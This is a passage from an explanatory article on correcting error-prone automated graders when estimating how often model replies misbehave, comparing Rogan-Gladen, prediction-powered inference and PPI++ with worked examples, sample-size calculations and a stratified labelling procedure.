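estimate = average grader score (unlabelled) − average of (grader score − human label) (labelled)

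The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus:

1.96 × √(s²(error)/n + s²(score)/N)

Here n is the number of labelled outputs, N is the number of unlabelled ones, s²(error) is the variance of the grader's errors and s²(score) is the variance of its scores. N is usually large, so the width depends mainly on how much the errors vary. The method assumes that both sets of outputs come from the same source.

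Suppose the grader flags 36% of 10,000 unlabelled replies, and people label another 400 chosen at random. They find misbehaviour in 72 of the 400 (18%). The grader flags 65 of those 72 and 82 of the other 328, or 36.75% of the sample. It therefore overstates the sample's misbehaviour rate by 18.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from 36% gives a corrected estimate of 17.25%.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% margin |
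|---|---|---|
| Grader's flags, uncorrected | 36.0% | ±0.9 points |
| The 400 human labels alone | 18.0% | ±3.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 16.9% | ±6.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 17.3% | ±4.3 points |
| PPI++ | 17.7% | ±3.2 points |

The uncorrected rate has the narrowest margin of error, but it is the only estimate that is badly wrong. Two of the corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone, because the grader's errors vary more than the human labels do.

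PPI++, from Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoids this by adjusting how much weight the grader gets:

estimate = human rate (labelled) + λ × (flagged rate (unlabelled) − flagged rate (labelled))

Setting λ to 0 gives the human rate alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. The method uses the λ that minimises the variance, about 0.4 here.

Correction saves much more labour when the grader is accurate. With a sensitivity of 0.95, a specificity of 0.98 and a true rate of 17%, ordinary prediction-powered inference would give a margin of error of about 1.7 points from 400 labelled replies. Matching that without the grader would take about 1,800 labelled replies.

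Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction works better than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. By their formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 93% for a behaviour with a true rate of 10%, and about 99% for one with a true rate of 1%. None of the seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies, was accurate enough at any true rate. GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

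### Tests of the corrections

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen has a higher variance than prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect, and that no standard method has a lower variance than PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They treated 10% of the votes as the labelled sample, repeated the split 1,000 times, and counted how often each 90% interval contained the true win rate.

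The uncorrected intervals never contained the true score for three of the six combinations of grader and opponent. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless for a score between 0 and 100. Each sample had only 41 to 49 votes, but by the standard formula those votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points, so the graders added no precision to the PPI++ estimates.

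*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested comparisons between models on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. Mistral Large was the grader.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
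| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence, and made the error much larger than no correction did. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ ranked the right model higher but overestimated the difference, and its interval did not contain the true value.

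Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared correction. This check can rule out a shared correction, as it would have for the biology results, but passing it doesn't justify using one. The mathematics results would have passed because the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two models that were practically tied.

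### Reusing old labels

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen despite its wide intervals because it still works when the rate of misbehaviour differs between the labelled sample and the new outputs. Suppose the labels come from an old batch in which half the replies were bad. The grader from the first example would have flagged 57.5% of that batch, which is 7.5 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those 7.5 points from the new flagged rate of 36% and report 28.5%, while Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 17%.

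This advantage depends on the grader having the same sensitivity and specificity on both batches. That is plausible when the same model answers the same kind of prompt and only the rate has changed. It is a poor assumption across models or attacks, because the errors of keyword lists and model graders vary a lot with a reply's wording and style. Labelling a fresh random sample from each model and condition removes the need for the assumption, and PPI++ then makes better use of the labels.

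### Multiplying by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the grader's precision. In the first example, 42% of the flags are correct, so the corrected rate is 36% × 0.42, or about 15%, compared with a true rate of 17%. The corrected rate always equals the true rate times the grader's sensitivity, so it falls short by the share of bad replies that the grader missed.

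That error is small when sensitivity is 0.90. But if two attacks each succeed 10% of the time, and the grader detects 90% of one attack's successes and 50% of the other's, the adjusted rates are 9% and 5%. The second attack would look weaker only because its harmful replies are harder to recognise.

Labelling some of the replies that the grader passed supplies the missing part:

true rate = flagged rate × precision + (1 − flagged rate) × share of passed replies that are bad

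If people find misbehaviour in 84 of 200 flagged replies and 5 of 200 passed ones, the estimate is 0.36 × 0.42 + 0.64 × 0.025, or 16.7%. The margin is about 2.8 points, slightly smaller than PPI++ achieved with 400 random labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* skipped the passed replies because labelling them was expected to use most of the budget on harmless replies that the grader had judged correctly. This saved a lot of work, but it means the adjusted rates are closer to minimum rates than to estimates.

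### How many labels

The usual formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

For a specificity near 0.95 and a margin of three percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03², or about 203. This counts only replies without the misbehaviour, so if 10% of replies contain it, people need to label about 226 replies chosen at random. A margin of one point would take about 1,825 replies without the misbehaviour.

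Knowing a grader's specificity to within three percentage points may not be enough to correct its scores accurately. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.95 and a true misbehaviour rate of 10%, the grader flags 13.5% of replies. If the evaluator's estimate of specificity is between 0.92 and 0.98, the corrected rate can be between 6.7% and 13.1%. For a true rate of 1%, the same uncertainty gives a range from −2.6% to 4.4%, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether any misbehaviour occurred.

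Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that when an evaluator assumes fixed error rates for the grader, a small mistake in the assumed specificity biases the result (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal mistake in sensitivity, where θ is the true rate of the behaviour being measured. That is 9 times as much when θ is 10% and 99 times when it is 1%. Their method uses the labelled sample to limit both specificity and sensitivity to a plausible range. In a test on unsafe replies, it reduced the mean squared error by about 9%, and by more than 30% when they had few labels and also grouped replies by the grader's confidence. A 30% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels, which is useful but doesn't make up for a very small sample.

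Sensitivity is harder to estimate when the behaviour is rare. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.90 to within ten points takes about 35 bad replies, which means labelling 350 replies if 10% are bad and 3,500 if 1% are. The problem remains if people label only the replies that the scorer passed. If they read 200 of these and find none bad, the true share of bad replies among them could still be as high as 1.5%, which is above the 1% overall rate in the second case. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled replies, none of them bad.

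Lee and colleagues give an unusually favourable example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The grader marks 30% of answers correct, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, so the corrected rate is zero and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. If the grader marked 50% correct, the same number of labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

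Developers who need to show that a rate is below some limit face the same problem. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flagged rate and then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the grader. Suppose the limit is 5%, the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.95, and people have labelled 400 replies, 20 of them bad. With 10,000 graded replies and a 5% risk of wrongly approving a model at the limit, a model passes under the paper's formula only if the grader flags fewer than 7.4% of replies, a corrected rate of 2.8%. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, a corrected rate of 4.4% would be low enough. With the 400 human labels alone, a model would pass at about 3.2%, so adding this grader makes the test slightly stricter instead of more powerful.

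### What a correction can't repair

All of these methods move the grader's rate towards the rate the human labellers would have reported. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, record compliance rather than usefulness, so collecting more labels would not show how often the replies would help someone do harm.

Labellers' mistakes also carry over into the corrected score. If labellers catch 90% of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of replies, and wrongly mark 5% of the other replies, the reference rate is nearly 6%, and even a perfect correction will return that figure. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) treats expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment because such assessment involves normative judgement, but experts can disagree. Nakamura and colleagues object that bias corrections usually assume one right label for every text. Where careful readers disagree,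 an evaluator can run the correction once for each of the two bounds described earlier and report both results.

The labelled sample must also play no part in designing the grader. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the method is valid only if the two are independent. If a researcher reads the labelled replies and adds their wording to a keyword list, the list will score those replies more accurately than the rest, and the correction will be too small. Researchers therefore need a separate set of replies for developing keyword lists and grader instructions.

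### A sampling procedure

An evaluator can use one set of human labels to correct and compare two graders, such as a keyword rule and a model grader that have each scored the same 10,000 replies from one model.

1. Write the codebook for the property in the claim, and finish adjusting both graders on other replies.
2. Sort the replies into four groups by the two verdicts, and draw a random sample from each group.
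3. Have at least two people label the sample independently, without seeing either verdict.
4. Multiply the share of bad replies in each sample by the size of its group, then add up the results.

| Keyword rule | Model grader | Replies | Bad in a sample of 100 | Estimated bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | 1,500 | 92 | 1,380 |
| Flags | Passes | 2,100 | 7 | 147 |
| Passes | Flags | 300 | 40 | 120 |
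| Passes | Passes | 6,100 | 1 | 61 |

The estimated rate is 1,708 in 10,000, or about 17%, while the keyword rule gives 36% and the model grader 18%. The model grader's rate is nearly right partly because its 300 false positives and 208 misses almost cancel.

Sensitivity and specificity must also come from the last column. The rule flagged 1,527 of the estimated 1,708 bad replies, a sensitivity of 89%. The raw sample counts would give 99 of 140, or 71%, because the sample contains far too many replies from the small group that only the model grader flagged.

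The estimate that both graders missed 61 bad replies is the least certain, because it rests on a single bad reply in a sample of 100. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the replies that both graders passed could include anywhere from 2 to about 330 bad ones. Any extra labels should go to this group first.

5. Repeat the sampling for every model and condition in the comparison. If the models answered the same prompts, calculate the interval for the difference from matched pairs of replies.
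6. Publish each grader's uncorrected rate, its sensitivity and specificity for each model, the corrected rate with its interval, and the human labels.

If the two graders rank the models differently and the interval for the corrected difference includes zero, the evaluator should report that the test could not distinguish between the models.
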